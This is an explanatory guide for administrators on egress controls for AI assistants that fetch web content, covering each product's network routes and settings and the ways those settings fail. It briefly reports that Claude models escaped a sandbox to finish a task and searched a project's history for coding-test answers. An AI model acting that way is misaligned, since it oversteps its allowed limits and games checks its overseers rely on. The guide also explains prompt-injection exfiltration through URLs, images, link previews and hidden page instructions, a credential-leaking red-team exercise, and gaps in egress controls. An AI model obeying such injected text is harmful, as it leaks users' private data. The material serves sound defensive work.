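# Network egress controls for AI assistants that retrieve web content through tools

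## How AI assistants reach the web and how a request carries data out

Network egress is traffic that leaves a computer system. An AI assistant produces egress whenever it searches the web, opens a page, runs code that contacts a server or reads a file from a connected service. Egress controls are rules and programs that determine which requests may go out. Companies used them long before language models existed, partly to stop infected machines from sending files to strangers. Assistants create a new use for these controls, because an assistant often works on an employee's documents and a stranger's web page at the same time, and text on the page can influence what the assistant does next.

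For example, an employee gives an assistant the address of a supplier's public web page and types, "Summarise this page and compare it with our contract." The assistant can read the contract in the company's document store.

### From the question to the request

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a network connection. It needs tools for that: programs that act on the model's output. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the sequence for the company's Claude models, and assistants from other companies follow much the same one. For the supplier's page it runs like this:

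1. The application sends the model the employee's message, along with a list of the available tools and the inputs that each tool accepts.
2. The model outputs a structured request: the name of the web fetch tool and, as its argument, the address of the supplier's page.
3. A program reads that output and sends an ordinary web request to the supplier's server. This is the outbound request that an egress control can refuse.
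4. The server returns the page, and the program adds its text to the conversation.
5. The model outputs a second structured request, this time for the document store, and a program adds the contract's text.
6. The model writes the comparison. Its output contains no further tool request, so the loop ends.

The loop could also have continued after step 5. With the contract already in the conversation, the model might output another fetch with a different address, and the program would carry it out unless a rule forbade it.

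Who runs the program in step 3 affects whether the customer can check a request before it leaves. On Anthropic's developer platform, the customer's application runs shell commands, desktop control and any tools the customer defines. Anthropic's servers run web search, web fetch and code execution, and one message from the application can set off several searches or code runs before an answer comes back. The response lists what ran, but usually after the fact, so the application has no chance to inspect an address before the request is sent.

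### The kinds of route

AI assistants can reach the web through search and fetch tools. A web search tool sends a query to a search engine or index and returns a list of results. The engine's operator receives the query, but the owners of the listed pages ordinarily do not. A web fetch tool retrieves the content of a given address, so the owner of that address does receive a request. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its Claude Desktop guide for companies that run Claude through another cloud provider. In the desktop application's chat and office-work modes, the model supplies only the target address of a fetch and cannot set headers, a message body or credentials, so any data leaked through the fetch has to fit in the address.

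Assistants usually run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. If the sandbox has an open connection, a few lines of code can upload a whole file. A browser can send data in more ways, because it runs the page's scripts, loads its images and uses the user's stored sign-ins. For example, Anthropic's Chrome extension works in the user's own browser "with the accounts they're already signed in to", so a website may treat the assistant's request as the user's own.

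A connector links the assistant to another service, such as a document store or a mailbox. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The model writes the inputs to each connector call, and whoever operates the server at the other end receives them.

Some requests come from the application that displays the answer. If the answer contains an image address, the application may load the image. If it contains a link, a messaging service may request the linked page to show a thumbnail and title. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that this preview makes the same type of request as a click, without anyone clicking. Data can therefore leave as soon as the answer appears.

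Vendors have known for years that loading an image can carry data out. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, recounts how its author reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft responded that May by generally preventing images from loading in Bing Chat. The problem has since reappeared in new products. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes how Microsoft Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. The way these messages were displayed let images in them carry data to an outside server, even though emailing the user looks like an internal action.

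### Where a request starts

A company's firewall can act only on traffic that crosses it. An assistant's requests can start on the AI provider's servers, on the user's device, or in a sandbox running in either place. A provider-side request, which is one sent by the provider's servers, goes from the provider's network to its destination without crossing the company's firewall.

With a remote connector, Claude contacts the MCP server from Anthropic's cloud even when the employee is using a program installed on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*. A server on a private company network therefore will not connect by default, although the same laptop can reach it directly. Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists the network addresses from which these calls leave. The owner of the receiving server can use the list to recognise the calls, but the firewall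 at the employee's office cannot filter them because they do not pass through it.

Where web fetch runs is less clear. For Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* states that web fetch runs server-side. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* states that in local sessions it runs on the member's device, as does the program that drives the model. The two accounts do not fully agree, and the safest reading is that where a fetch request originates depends on the product and the mode. The location of search can also vary. In the Claude Desktop set-up for other cloud providers, search normally runs at the company that hosts the model, but an administrator can add a search component that runs in the desktop application instead.

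| Request in Anthropic's products | Where it starts | Does it cross the company's firewall? |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Usually the servers of the company hosting the model | Usually no |
| Web fetch | Provider's servers or user's device, depending on product and mode | Only from the device |
| Code in a cloud session | Sandbox on the provider's infrastructure | No |
| Code in a local Cowork session | Virtual machine on the user's device | Yes |
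| Browser | User's device | Yes |
| Remote connector | Provider's servers | No |
| Local MCP server | User's device | Yes, for any outside request |

Each "yes" assumes that the device is on the company's network rather than, say, an employee's home connection. The reader's device generally fetches the images in an answer. The messaging company often makes the requests for link previews, and PromptArmor's records of these requests include some from Slack's and Telegram's bots.

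### What a web address carries

A URL, the full address of a page, tells the network where to go and tells the server what to return. Take this invented one:

`https://library.example/books/search?subject=roses&town=Leeds`

The IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, set the names for the parts of a URL in January 2005. The scheme (`https`) comes first, followed by the host, `library.example`, which identifies the server. The path, `/books/search`, identifies something on that server. Everything after the question mark is the query, which here contains a subject and a town.

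To retrieve the page, a program sends a GET request, the kind browsers use to load pages. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) classes GET as "safe", unlike POST, the usual method for submitting data. "Safe" here means that the request does not ask the server to change anything, and the term does not cover confidentiality. The server needs the path and query to find the page, and most servers log them with the time and the sender's network address.

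Suppose the user mentioned Leeds only in a private note, and the assistant added the town to make the search more useful. The library's log now contains the line `GET /books/search?subject=roses&town=Leeds`, and whoever keeps the log can read where the user lives. This is true even if the library has no books on roses or the server replies that the page does not exist, because the web address arrived before the reply was sent. Removing the query would not help, since a path such as `/leeds/roses` carries the same information. Encryption protects the web address from eavesdroppers in transit, but the receiving server decrypts it. Encryption also hides the path and query from an ordinary firewall, which can detect the host at most.

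An assistant that can only read web pages can therefore still send data out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) says this of its own products and adds that the user may never notice, because the request can happen in the background. Contracts with the AI provider do not cover the copy of the data that the site receives. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* says that the basic version of the tool qualifies for an arrangement under which Anthropic retains no data, but the publisher of a fetched site may keep whatever the URL contained. Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, confirmed that data can leave this way from a deployed version of ChatGPT, when a fictitious birth date appeared in the access log of their test server.

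### Prompt injection and exfiltration

The assistant in the library example was careless, but an attacker can cause the same kind of request deliberately through prompt injection. Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an assistant reads, so that the assistant acts against its user's wishes. For example, the supplier's page might list prices and also tell AI assistants to request another page with contract figures in its address. If the model complies, the result is exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data to an outside party.

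Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains why models obey instructions found in web pages. Models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably rank those instructions by source, since the user's message and the fetched page reach the model as one sequence of text. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes text that a program should have treated as data. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users themselves try to talk a model out of its rules. A company that confuses the two may dismiss prompt injection because it thinks the only risk is embarrassing answers.

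*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls the merging of trusted and untrusted text "context flattening". It also compares the assistant to a confused deputy, a term from computer security for a program that misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Here, the assistant has access to the company's network that the attacker lacks.

Their experiment also shows that reading the assistant's answers is a poor way to detect a leak. They built a test assistant that automatically fetched the address in a user's message, placed instructions in the fetched page, and recorded every request that reached a collecting server. The user asked only for a summary, but the assistant could send private data to the server and then return a summary with nothing suspicious in it. The instructions could sit in a page's title or description, which applications often read automatically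 and users seldom see.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". In the contract comparison, the document store holds the private data, the supplier's page is the untrusted content, and the fetch tool can communicate externally. A single tool can provide more than one of these elements. Willison (2026) observes that a fetch tool can both bring in hostile instructions and carry data out through the addresses it requests. A connector to GitHub, a service where programmers store code, provided all three because it could read public messages from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

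Removing any one element would in principle prevent the leak, but the first two are hard to give up. People connect an assistant to their documents so that it can use them, and most of the web is content that somebody else controls. Willison (2026) concludes that the way out is by far the easiest element to restrict without making the assistant much less useful. The dozens of leaks he has collected since 2023 support this, because vendors usually fixed them by blocking the way out. Developers have also had real success training models to resist injected instructions, but Willison objects that an attacker can rephrase an instruction and try again, whereas a blocked connection stays blocked however the instruction is worded.

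Limiting outbound requests does not remove injected text from the content an assistant reads. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that limits outbound requests from ChatGPT to block the final stage of exfiltration, but says that injected text in a cached page or an uploaded file can still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response. In the running example, this would prevent the supplier's page from extracting the contract price, but the page could still lead the assistant to report falsely that the supplier's terms match the contract. An egress limit also does not protect files in the document store from being altered if the assistant is allowed to edit them.

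### What sets off an unwanted request

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes three sources of risk: users who maliciously or carelessly direct the assistant to do something harmful, models that take a harmful action nobody asked for, and outside attackers who work through tools, files or the network.

Deceived users are a serious case because the harmful instruction arrives with the user's authority. In February 2026, in a controlled exercise, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague by email to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt asked Claude to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that look for a conflict between the user's wishes and a page's instructions could not detect the attack, since the request came from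 the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment work in this situation: a network rule that blocks the transfer whatever its purpose, and a file rule that keeps the credentials out of reach.

A model can also cause the problem without an attacker. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding paths that nobody thought to close, so blocking the most likely outbound route may only move the traffic to another.

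## Listing every route to the internet and the setting that governs it

Because traffic can move from a blocked route to an open one, an administrator needs a complete list of routes before choosing what to block. It is better to build this list from the assistant's tools and then look up their settings than to start with the vendor's settings page, because a tool without a setting will still appear on the list. The settings page groups switches by product feature, and a switch labelled "network access" may apply only to code that the assistant runs.

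### The inventory procedure

The inventory is a table with one row for each tool in each product. An administrator can fill it in as follows:

1. List every assistant that staff use and every tool in it that can send a request. The usual ones are search, fetch, code execution, browsers, connectors and control of the user's screen. Images and links in answers need a row too, because displaying them can set off a request.
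2. Record where each request starts: on the provider's servers, on the user's device or in a sandbox.
3. Record the exact name of the setting that covers the tool, its place in the console and its current value.
4. Look up what the documentation excludes from that setting, and check that each excluded tool has a row of its own.
5. Date the row.

The exclusions are easy to miss because vendors tend to put them in a short note after a long description of what the setting does. The documentation will not provide an answer for some cells, either because it omits the information or because it contradicts itself. The safest entry for those cells is "unknown", and the administrator should treat the route as open until a test shows that it is closed.

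Noting when a change takes effect also helps. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic applies network settings when a session is created. If an owner tightens them at noon, a session that started at eleven keeps its earlier access.

### Claude on a Team or Enterprise plan

A hypothetical law firm with 200 people has an Enterprise plan for Claude, and its lawyers use chat and Cowork on company laptops. A remote connector lets Claude read client files in the firm's document store. The lawyers also have Microsoft 365 Copilot. The firm's IT manager wants to know whether anything in a client file could reach an outside server.

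"Allow network egress", under code execution in the organisation's settings, looks like the most relevant setting. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* describes four options for owners: turn network access off, allow only package managers (services from which programs download code libraries), allow package managers and domains that the owner names, or allow all domains except those on Anthropic's legal blocklist. With access off, Claude can still build spreadsheets and analyse data using software already in the sandbox, but the code cannot send anything out.

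That protection covers code only. According to a note on the same page, MCP connectors can still communicate whatever the setting. In its guidance on Cowork, Anthropic lists web fetch, web search and MCP connectors, including the Chrome extension, as exclusions. An IT manager who read only the page about creating files would not learn that search and fetch are excluded too.

The default setting also needs checking in the console. New Enterprise organisations start with network access off. For Team plans, Anthropic gives two different defaults on the same page: off in the list of plans, and on for package managers in the set-up instructions.

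#### Search and fetch

An owner turns on web search for the whole organisation with a separate switch. According to Anthropic's *Enable and use web search*, this switch also turns on web fetch, which lets Claude open any page whose address the user supplies, and image results, which come from Microsoft's Bing search engine. A firm cannot use this switch to enable search without fetch.

In the older interface, each user can turn web search on or off for a single chat. The newer interface, which merges chat and Cowork, has no such toggle, and Claude searches when it judges that a search would help. Team and Enterprise organisations get the newer interface only if "Chat and Cowork unified" is on. If the law firm adopts it, lawyers can still ask Claude not to search, but the owner's switch will be the only setting that removes the tool from a chat.

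Anthropic's two accounts of where fetch runs in Cowork also disagree about which setting covers it. According to the Team and Enterprise guidance, fetch can reach only search results and addresses the user has shared, and the egress permissions don't apply to it. According to the architecture overview, the organisation's egress settings do apply to fetch in local sessions. The law firm has turned egress off, so Cowork can still fetch a page from a laptop if the guidance is right, but not if the overview is. The IT manager should list this route as unresolved and assume that it is open.

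#### Browsers and control of the screen

Claude can also reach the web through the browser built into the desktop application and through the user's own Chrome with Anthropic's extension. Each has its own setting, so turning off one does not affect the other. On Enterprise plans, both are on unless the organisation has turned them off. If both are on and the user's preferred browser is offline, Claude tells the user and continues in the other, unless the user asked for a browser by name.

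The two browsers share one list of permitted and blocked sites, which Anthropic keeps under the settings for the Chrome extension. They differ in their access to the user's accounts, because the built-in browser starts without the user's sign-ins. However, a user can import cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in to a site. Cookie import is on by default. Turning it off prevents new imports but does not delete cookies already imported, so the inventory should record whether anyone used the feature before it was turned off.

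Computer use, in which Claude clicks and types on the user's screen, is a less obvious route to the internet. On Team and Enterprise plans, it does not work in tasks started with the Cowork option, but an owner can turn it on in the newer interface. Claude asks permission for each application, but Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that a link Claude clicks in an approved application will open even if the user has not approved the application that opens it. Approving an email program could therefore lead to a web request from a browser the user never approved.

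#### Connectors and local extensions

For connectors, Cowork has an organisation setting called "Allow 'Always allow' for connector tools". It is off by default, so in each new task members must approve tools that can write data. The setting controls how often people must approve calls and does not limit where the calls go. Tools that only read data don't need approval if the connector labels them as read-only, but Anthropic notes that most custom connectors lack these labels. Members of the law firm may therefore have to approve calls to its custom connector even when Claude only reads a file.

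MCP servers can also run on a laptop, as part of a plugin or a desktop extension. They have the same permissions as any other program there, including network access. A company controls them through its device management software rather than the organisation's settings, using two keys that Anthropic provides, `isLocalDevMcpEnabled` and `isDesktopExtensionEnabled`. At many firms, different people manage the laptops and the Claude account, so the inventory needs input from both people.

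The "Run Cowork in the cloud" setting affects several rows at once because it moves Claude's work from the laptop to Anthropic's servers. By default, it is off for Enterprise plans and on for Team plans. The same egress permissions apply to code in both places, but traffic from code running in the cloud does not pass through the firm's firewall. Local MCP servers do not run in cloud sessions, and browser traffic still comes from the user's laptop. Cloud sessions can also read mail and documents through connectors, so moving the code to an isolated machine does not by itself separate client files from the web.

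### The same tool under a different setting

The law firm's rows would be wrong for a company that uses the same desktop application with a different model provider. Claude Desktop can run with a model hosted by a third party, such as Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. In that set-up, the administrator writes a host allowlist under the key `coworkEgressAllowedHosts`, and the list does apply to web fetch in Chat and Cowork. The application sends each fetch from the user's device, and it first checks every address against the list, including any address a site redirects to. If the list is empty or missing, the application refuses every fetch.

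That list does not apply to search, whether search runs at the company hosting the model or in the desktop application. To turn off search, an administrator has to add `WebSearch` to a separate list of disabled tools.

Even within this set-up, the effect of the allowlist varies:

- In Code sessions, where Claude works as a programming assistant, each listed host becomes one that Claude may fetch from without asking. The list does not block fetches from other hosts, and in the default mode Claude does not ask the user about those either.
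- Shell commands in a Code session can reach only the listed hosts when they run in the sandbox. On Windows they run outside it and can reach any host that the company's network allows.
- Plugins can bring their own command-line tools into the Cowork sandbox. Such a tool may contact any host that its plugin names, even if the administrator never listed it.
- A company can route web fetch through its own MCP server. That server then decides which hosts to contact, and the allowlist no longer limits fetches.

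Claude for Government comes closer to a single control because its "Allowed network hosts" list covers both web fetch and shell commands in Chat and Cowork. The list does not cover web search, connectors or the application's own connections.

The name "web fetch" is therefore not enough to identify the setting. If the law firm moved its model to Amazon Bedrock, its IT manager would have to rewrite the fetch row, even though the lawyers would see the same application. The row should name the tool, the product, the hosting arrangement and the mode.

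### How other vendors divide the tools

Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant, has one switch called "Web search and web fetch tools". According to the November 26, 2026 version of Kiro's documentation, the switch is on by default, and turning it off hides both tools from every user in the account or organisation. Its name is clearer than that of Anthropic's switch, which mentions only search but also controls fetch. Kiro's switch covers only those two tools, so shell commands and connectors need their own rows.

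Cassidy, a platform on which businesses build AI agents, has an "Enable internet access" setting where administrators choose which domains an agent's code may reach. Cassidy states that the setting does not apply to web search, web fetch, MCP connectors or other connectors, so it covers less than its name suggests. The "None" option under allowed domains could also mislead administrators, because code can still reach any custom domains on the list. Only turning off the main switch blocks code from every domain. New organisations start with access to package managers and custom domains, while those that predate the setting keep access to all domains until someone changes it.

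#### ChatGPT

Administrators of a ChatGPT workspace can turn web search on or off. This setting covers ChatGPT and any GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) that members create in the workspace. It does not cover GPTs made by third parties, which administrators manage elsewhere.

Lockdown Mode limits outbound requests from several of ChatGPT's tools at once to make exfiltration harder. It does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a company that turns it on would protect its lawyers who use ChatGPT but not its developers who use Codex.

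Lockdown Mode's effect on connected apps depends on the type of account. For personal accounts and small-business accounts that customers set up themselves, it blocks an app's live access to outside services and its ability to write data where these conflict with the mode's protections. In workspaces with central administration, it does not automatically disable every app, so administrators have to decide which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them to avoid write actions unless they are confident that an attacker could not see the result. Two companies with Lockdown Mode on could therefore have quite different connector rows.

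#### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot's main control is the "Allow web search in Copilot" policy. Administrators can use it to turn web search on everywhere, off everywhere, or off in Work mode, where Copilot draws on the company's own documents, but on in Web mode and Copilot Chat. If nobody configures the policy, search is generally available. Users also have their own setting, which Microsoft extended to more parts of Copilot in July 2026, but they cannot use it to turn on search that an administrator has turned off.

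With search on, Copilot sends Bing a few words instead of the user's whole question or document. Those words can still be sensitive. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user writes that their company is considering acquiring a business called Fabrikam, and Copilot searches for "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". For a law firm working on a confidential takeover, the target's name may be the most important secret in the file. Microsoft removes the user's and the company's identifiers from the query and promises to treat it as confidential, but its usual data protection addendum for business customers does not apply to these queries. Administrators can look up the exact queries in Copilot's logs.

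The policy does not control access to individual sites. For Researcher, a Copilot agent that compiles longer reports, Microsoft confirms that administrators can turn web search off entirely but cannot allow or block individual websites. In October 2025, a version of Researcher became available that operates a virtual computer, so it can use interactive pages and pages behind a sign-in. Microsoft (2025) turned this version on by default and let administrators configure it.

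Browser tasks in Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, run in the user's Edge browser, with the user's existing sign-ins and under the organisation's browsing policies, according to Collab365's *Copilot Cowork now inherits browser controls* (2026). Those policies are separate from the Copilot search policy, whose administrator may never have reviewed them with an AI agent in mind.

#### Gemini

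Google organises its controls for the Gemini app mainly by data source. One switch lets Gemini use Workspace apps such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar, and another covers Maps, YouTube, Hotels and Flights. Google manages access to outside services such as GitHub separately. The two switches help determine what private data Gemini can read, but neither controls general web search.

Workspace Studio, Google's tool for building automated workflows, has a box labelled "Allow Google web search". Google's *Control Gemini sources for Workspace Studio flows* lists it beside a separate box for Workspace content, so an administrator can let a workflow read company files without letting it search the web. The web search box might not govern the Gemini app, so search in the app needs its own row, marked "unknown" until the administrator finds the control or Google confirms that none exists.

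Gemini Enterprise agents have another set of controls, in the security section of the console. Access is on by default. According to Google's *Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents*, the settings for a specific agent override the general ones, so a few agents can still have access to company data when the general switch is off.

### The law firm's table

The law firm's IT manager checks the Claude console on December 1, 2026, the laptops' management software on December 2 and the Microsoft settings on December 3. The settings below are real, but the firm and the values are invented.

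| Route | Where the request starts | Setting that covers it | What the setting leaves out | Firm's value and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in chat and Cowork | Anthropic's sandbox for chat; virtual machine on the laptop for Cowork | Allow network egress | Search, fetch, connectors, Claude in Chrome | Off, Dec 1 |
| Web search and image results | Anthropic's servers | Web search | Browsers, connectors, code | On, Dec 1 |
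| Web fetch in chat | Anthropic's servers | Web search | Browsers, connectors, code | On, Dec 1 |
| Web fetch in Cowork | Anthropic's servers or the laptop | Unknown: documentation conflicts | Unknown | Assume open, Dec 1 |
| Built-in browser | Laptop | Built-in browser | Claude in Chrome | On by default, Dec 1 |
| Claude in Chrome | Laptop | Claude in Chrome | Built-in browser, apart from the shared site list | Off, Dec 1 |
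| Computer use | Laptop | Owner's computer use setting | Links that open in other applications | Off, Dec 1 |
| Document store connector | Anthropic's servers | Organisation's policy for the connector's tools | What the receiving server does with the data | On, Dec 1 |
| Local MCP servers and desktop extensions | Laptop | Two device management keys | Remote connectors | Not set, Dec 2 |
| Copilot web search | Microsoft's servers | Allow web search in Copilot | Browser tasks | Not configured, so on, Dec 3 |
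| Copilot Cowork browser tasks | User's Edge browser | Organisation's browsing policies | Copilot web search | Not reviewed for AI use, Dec 3 |
| Images and links in answers | Usually the reader's device | None found | Not applicable | Assume open, Dec 3 |

Even with "Allow network egress" set to "off", a lawyer can read a client file through the connector and open a stranger's web page in the same chat. That chat has all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta. Before making the table, the IT manager could have looked at that setting and wrongly told the partners that Claude had no internet access.

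The table also helps the firm decide what to do first. The built-in browser is on only because nobody turned it off, so if no lawyer needs it, the firm can remove it without losing anything useful. The device management keys are similar. Web search is harder to turn off because lawyers use it every day and doing so would also remove fetch from chat. "Off" in the table means only that the route is closed according to the documentation, so the firm still has to test whether a request gets through.

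The rows cover only the firm's own accounts. On the same laptop, a lawyer could sign in to a personal Claude account, where none of the firm's settings apply. Pluto Security, which has examined Cowork's internals, calls this a major and easily overlooked gap. On Enterprise plans, a company can close it with tenant restrictions. Its web proxy adds a header with the organisation's identifier to requests bound for Anthropic, and Claude then blocks accounts from outside that organisation. The proxy must be able to decrypt web traffic to add the header. Team plans did not have this option when Pluto wrote its guide.

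New products need new rows as well. If the firm adds Claude to Slack, for instance, Claude's requests to the firm's systems will come from an address range that all of Anthropic's services share, and Anthropic does not offer customers separate ranges. Allowing the range through the firewall therefore lets in all of Anthropic's infrastructure, and the list of allowed websites attached to each credential determines which of the firm's systems Claude can call.

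### Keeping the table current

The dates in the last column matter because the products and their documentation change within months. Pluto's guide, written earlier in 2026 when Cowork was still a research preview, lists web search as the documented exception to the egress controls. By November, Anthropic's list of exceptions also included web fetch and MCP connectors.

The longer list does not show that new routes had opened. Pluto had already found that the Chrome extension worked outside the sandbox, with the user's real sign-ins, but did not name it among the documented exceptions. A short list of exclusions therefore does not show that a setting covers everything else, which is another reason for an administrator to start with the tools.

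Defaults and menus have changed too. In late October, the switch for the built-in browser was on the Cowork page of the organisation's settings. By November, Anthropic had moved it under Capabilities, so instructions a few weeks old would have sent the IT manager to the wrong page. According to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*, the number of capabilities that an Enterprise organisation can assign by role has grown from 14 to 19. Team plans still have only organisation-wide switches.

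A vendor can open a route by changing a default, even if nobody at the customer's company changes a setting. Pluto's guide lists the Chrome extension as off by default on Enterprise plans, but Anthropic now turns it on by default unless the organisation has already disabled it. A firm that recorded the extension as "off by default" in its table and never set the switch itself should check that row again.

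## Why an administrator setting may not hold as a security boundary

A setting that the inventory lists as covering a route can still let requests through. It may work only if the user doesn't change it, if a sandbox starts properly or if the right value reaches every laptop. A security boundary has to hold even when an attacker, a user or the model tries to get around it.

### The reference monitor test

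A panel working for the US Air Force set out a test in 1972 that still applies. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Guarded buildings and protected lines kept outsiders away, but they could not stop someone with a legitimate account from writing a program to read other people's files. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. The mechanism that does the checking has three requirements:

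- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be tamper-proof. A check that an attacker can alter or switch off gives no protection.
- It must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. Testers who fail to break in have shown only that they did not find a flaw.

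Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but the computer suspended that check while the operating system worked on a program's behalf, such as when reading input. The check was therefore not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism did not help, because it had at least 200,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and test teams had broken into it several times.

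An assistant that has read a hostile web page resembles the Air Force's malicious user, because it has legitimate access and may misuse it. The egress mechanism has to check outbound requests against a list of permitted destinations. Anderson blamed the failures of commercial systems on designers who had planned for accidents rather than attacks. Many administrator settings likewise work well for cooperative staff but have gaps that an attacker could use.

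### Requests that bypass the check

Some settings remove one tool but leave another that can reach the same host. In Claude Desktop, a user can set web fetch to "Blocked" so that new sessions start without it, but shell commands and browser tools can still reach whatever the company's configuration allows. Anthropic similarly warns that restricting web fetch in Claude Code does not prevent network access if Claude can also run shell commands, because ordinary download programs can open any address. In both cases, the check applies only to web fetch, so closing the gap requires limiting network access from the shell and the browser too.

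An administrator might instead forbid download programs by name. Claude Code supports such rules, but they match the text of a command against a pattern, and a differently written command can start the same program without matching. Anthropic says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold. Similarly, the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code says that the built-in file tools and the shell can reach the same secrets but are governed by different layers, so a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

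#### Lists that only grant permission

A list of allowed hosts may not block other hosts, although people tend to read it that way. In the Claude Desktop set-up for other model providers, `coworkEgressAllowedHosts` limits web fetch to the listed hosts in Chat and Cowork, but in Code sessions it only grants permission to fetch from them. Claude can still fetch from unlisted hosts without asking in Auto mode, the default, and in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

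As a remedy, Anthropic lets administrators either set `WebFetch` to "ask" under `builtinToolPolicy`, so that the user has to approve every fetch, or remove the tool by adding it to `disabledBuiltinTools`. Only removing the tool reliably prevents harmful fetches through it, because a user who is asked may approve one.

According to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Codex administrators can list the domains that sandboxed commands may contact. Domains that users add are also allowed unless administrators set `managed_allowed_domains_only`.

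#### Sandboxes that do not run

Claude Code's sandbox does not run on Windows, or on Linux computers that lack the software it needs, so the same host list does not limit shell commands in Code sessions on those machines. As of May 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Code by default showed a warning and then ran the commands without a sandbox. A company that sent the same configuration to all its laptops could therefore have a network limit only on the Macs.

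The setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` makes a missing sandbox cause an error instead of letting commands run unrestricted. It does not help on a laptop that can never run the sandbox, where the remedy is to disable Code sessions.

Commands can also run outside a working sandbox. When the sandbox's restrictions cause a command to fail, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission rules. Administrators can disable these retries by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points, start outside the sandbox regardless of this setting. Anthropic notes that hooks, like local MCP servers, can reach any host the company's network allows.

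### Missing and empty values

According to Anthropic's documentation, when an administrator leaves `coworkEgressAllowedHosts` blank, the setting can allow either nothing or everything, depending on the tool and on how the configuration reached the laptop.

| Where the list applies | No value set | Empty list |
|---|---|---|
| Web fetch by the application in Chat and Cowork | Refuses every fetch | Refuses every fetch |
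| Sandboxed shell in Code, configuration from the console, a bootstrap server or device management | Reaches no host | Reaches no host |
| Shell in Code, configuration only in a local file | Normally no limit on hosts | Reaches no host if the sandbox can run |
| Shell in Code where the sandbox cannot run | Any host the company's network allows | Any host the company's network allows |
| Preview pane in Code | No limit on hosts | Loads content only from the device |

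If a company copies the local file to its laptops with a script, an unset key does not turn the sandbox on, even if device management software controls those laptops in other respects. An unset key turns the sandbox on only if the company delivers Claude Desktop's own configuration through a managed source. Administrators can check whether a laptop has an unset key or an empty list in the application's settings window, which labels the first "Not set" and the second "Allow none".

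An explicit empty list of allowed domains is safer, but the program still has to handle it correctly. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a bug in Anthropic's sandbox software. Before version 0.0.16 fixed the bug, the software did not properly enforce the network sandbox if the policy contained no allowed domains. The strictest policy could therefore let requests out, and an administrator could not have found the problem by reading the configuration, which was correct. The entry rates the severity as low.

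Codex also treats missing and empty values differently. An empty list of approved MCP servers disables all of them, but leaving the list out imposes no restriction. A policy that does not mention the browser or computer use features allows them. OpenAI's general rule is that omitted keys "remain unconstrained". The remedy in all these products is to write out every value, including those that match the current default.

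### Changes that arrive late

Changes to a setting may not take effect immediately. Changes to Cowork's network settings, or a user's choice to block web search or fetch in Claude Desktop, may not affect a session that is already running. On Enterprise plans, role changes can take up to 15 minutes to apply. If an owner turns off network access because of a suspected leak, someone also has to end any open sessions.

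Another gap is that a program that downloads its policy may run without it. Claude Code can fetch an organisation's managed settings from Anthropic's servers at startup and then check for updates every hour. On a computer with no saved copy, the session may open before the settings arrive. Anthropic says that when a developer signs in at startup, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the settings, then opens the session without them. If the download fails, Claude Code normally uses the last saved copy. If there is none, it continues without the settings and shows a warning in interactive sessions. As of June 2026, Codex also continued without its cloud policy if it had no valid copy and could not fetch one.

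Anthropic can require an organisation's settings to load before a session starts, and an administrator can impose a similar rule with `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`. Claude Code then exits if it cannot get a fresh copy, so developers cannot start it when Anthropic's server is unreachable. A vendor that wants its product to keep working during an outage has a reason not to make this the default, so a company that needs the stricter behaviour has to select it.

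### Settings that the user can change

Users can turn off Lockdown Mode in some types of ChatGPT account but not in others. On personal accounts and Business accounts that customers set up themselves, users can turn it off for a single chat from the message box, so it protects only those who leave it on. In workspaces with central administration, administrators assign the mode through a role. According to OpenAI, another role cannot restore what the Lockdown role restricts, so a workspace owner has to remove the member from the Lockdown role.

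Claude Desktop lets users restrict web search and fetch more than the company requires, but not less. This is useful for a careful employee, but the company cannot rely on the added restrictions because Anthropic describes them as a preference that the user can reverse at any time.

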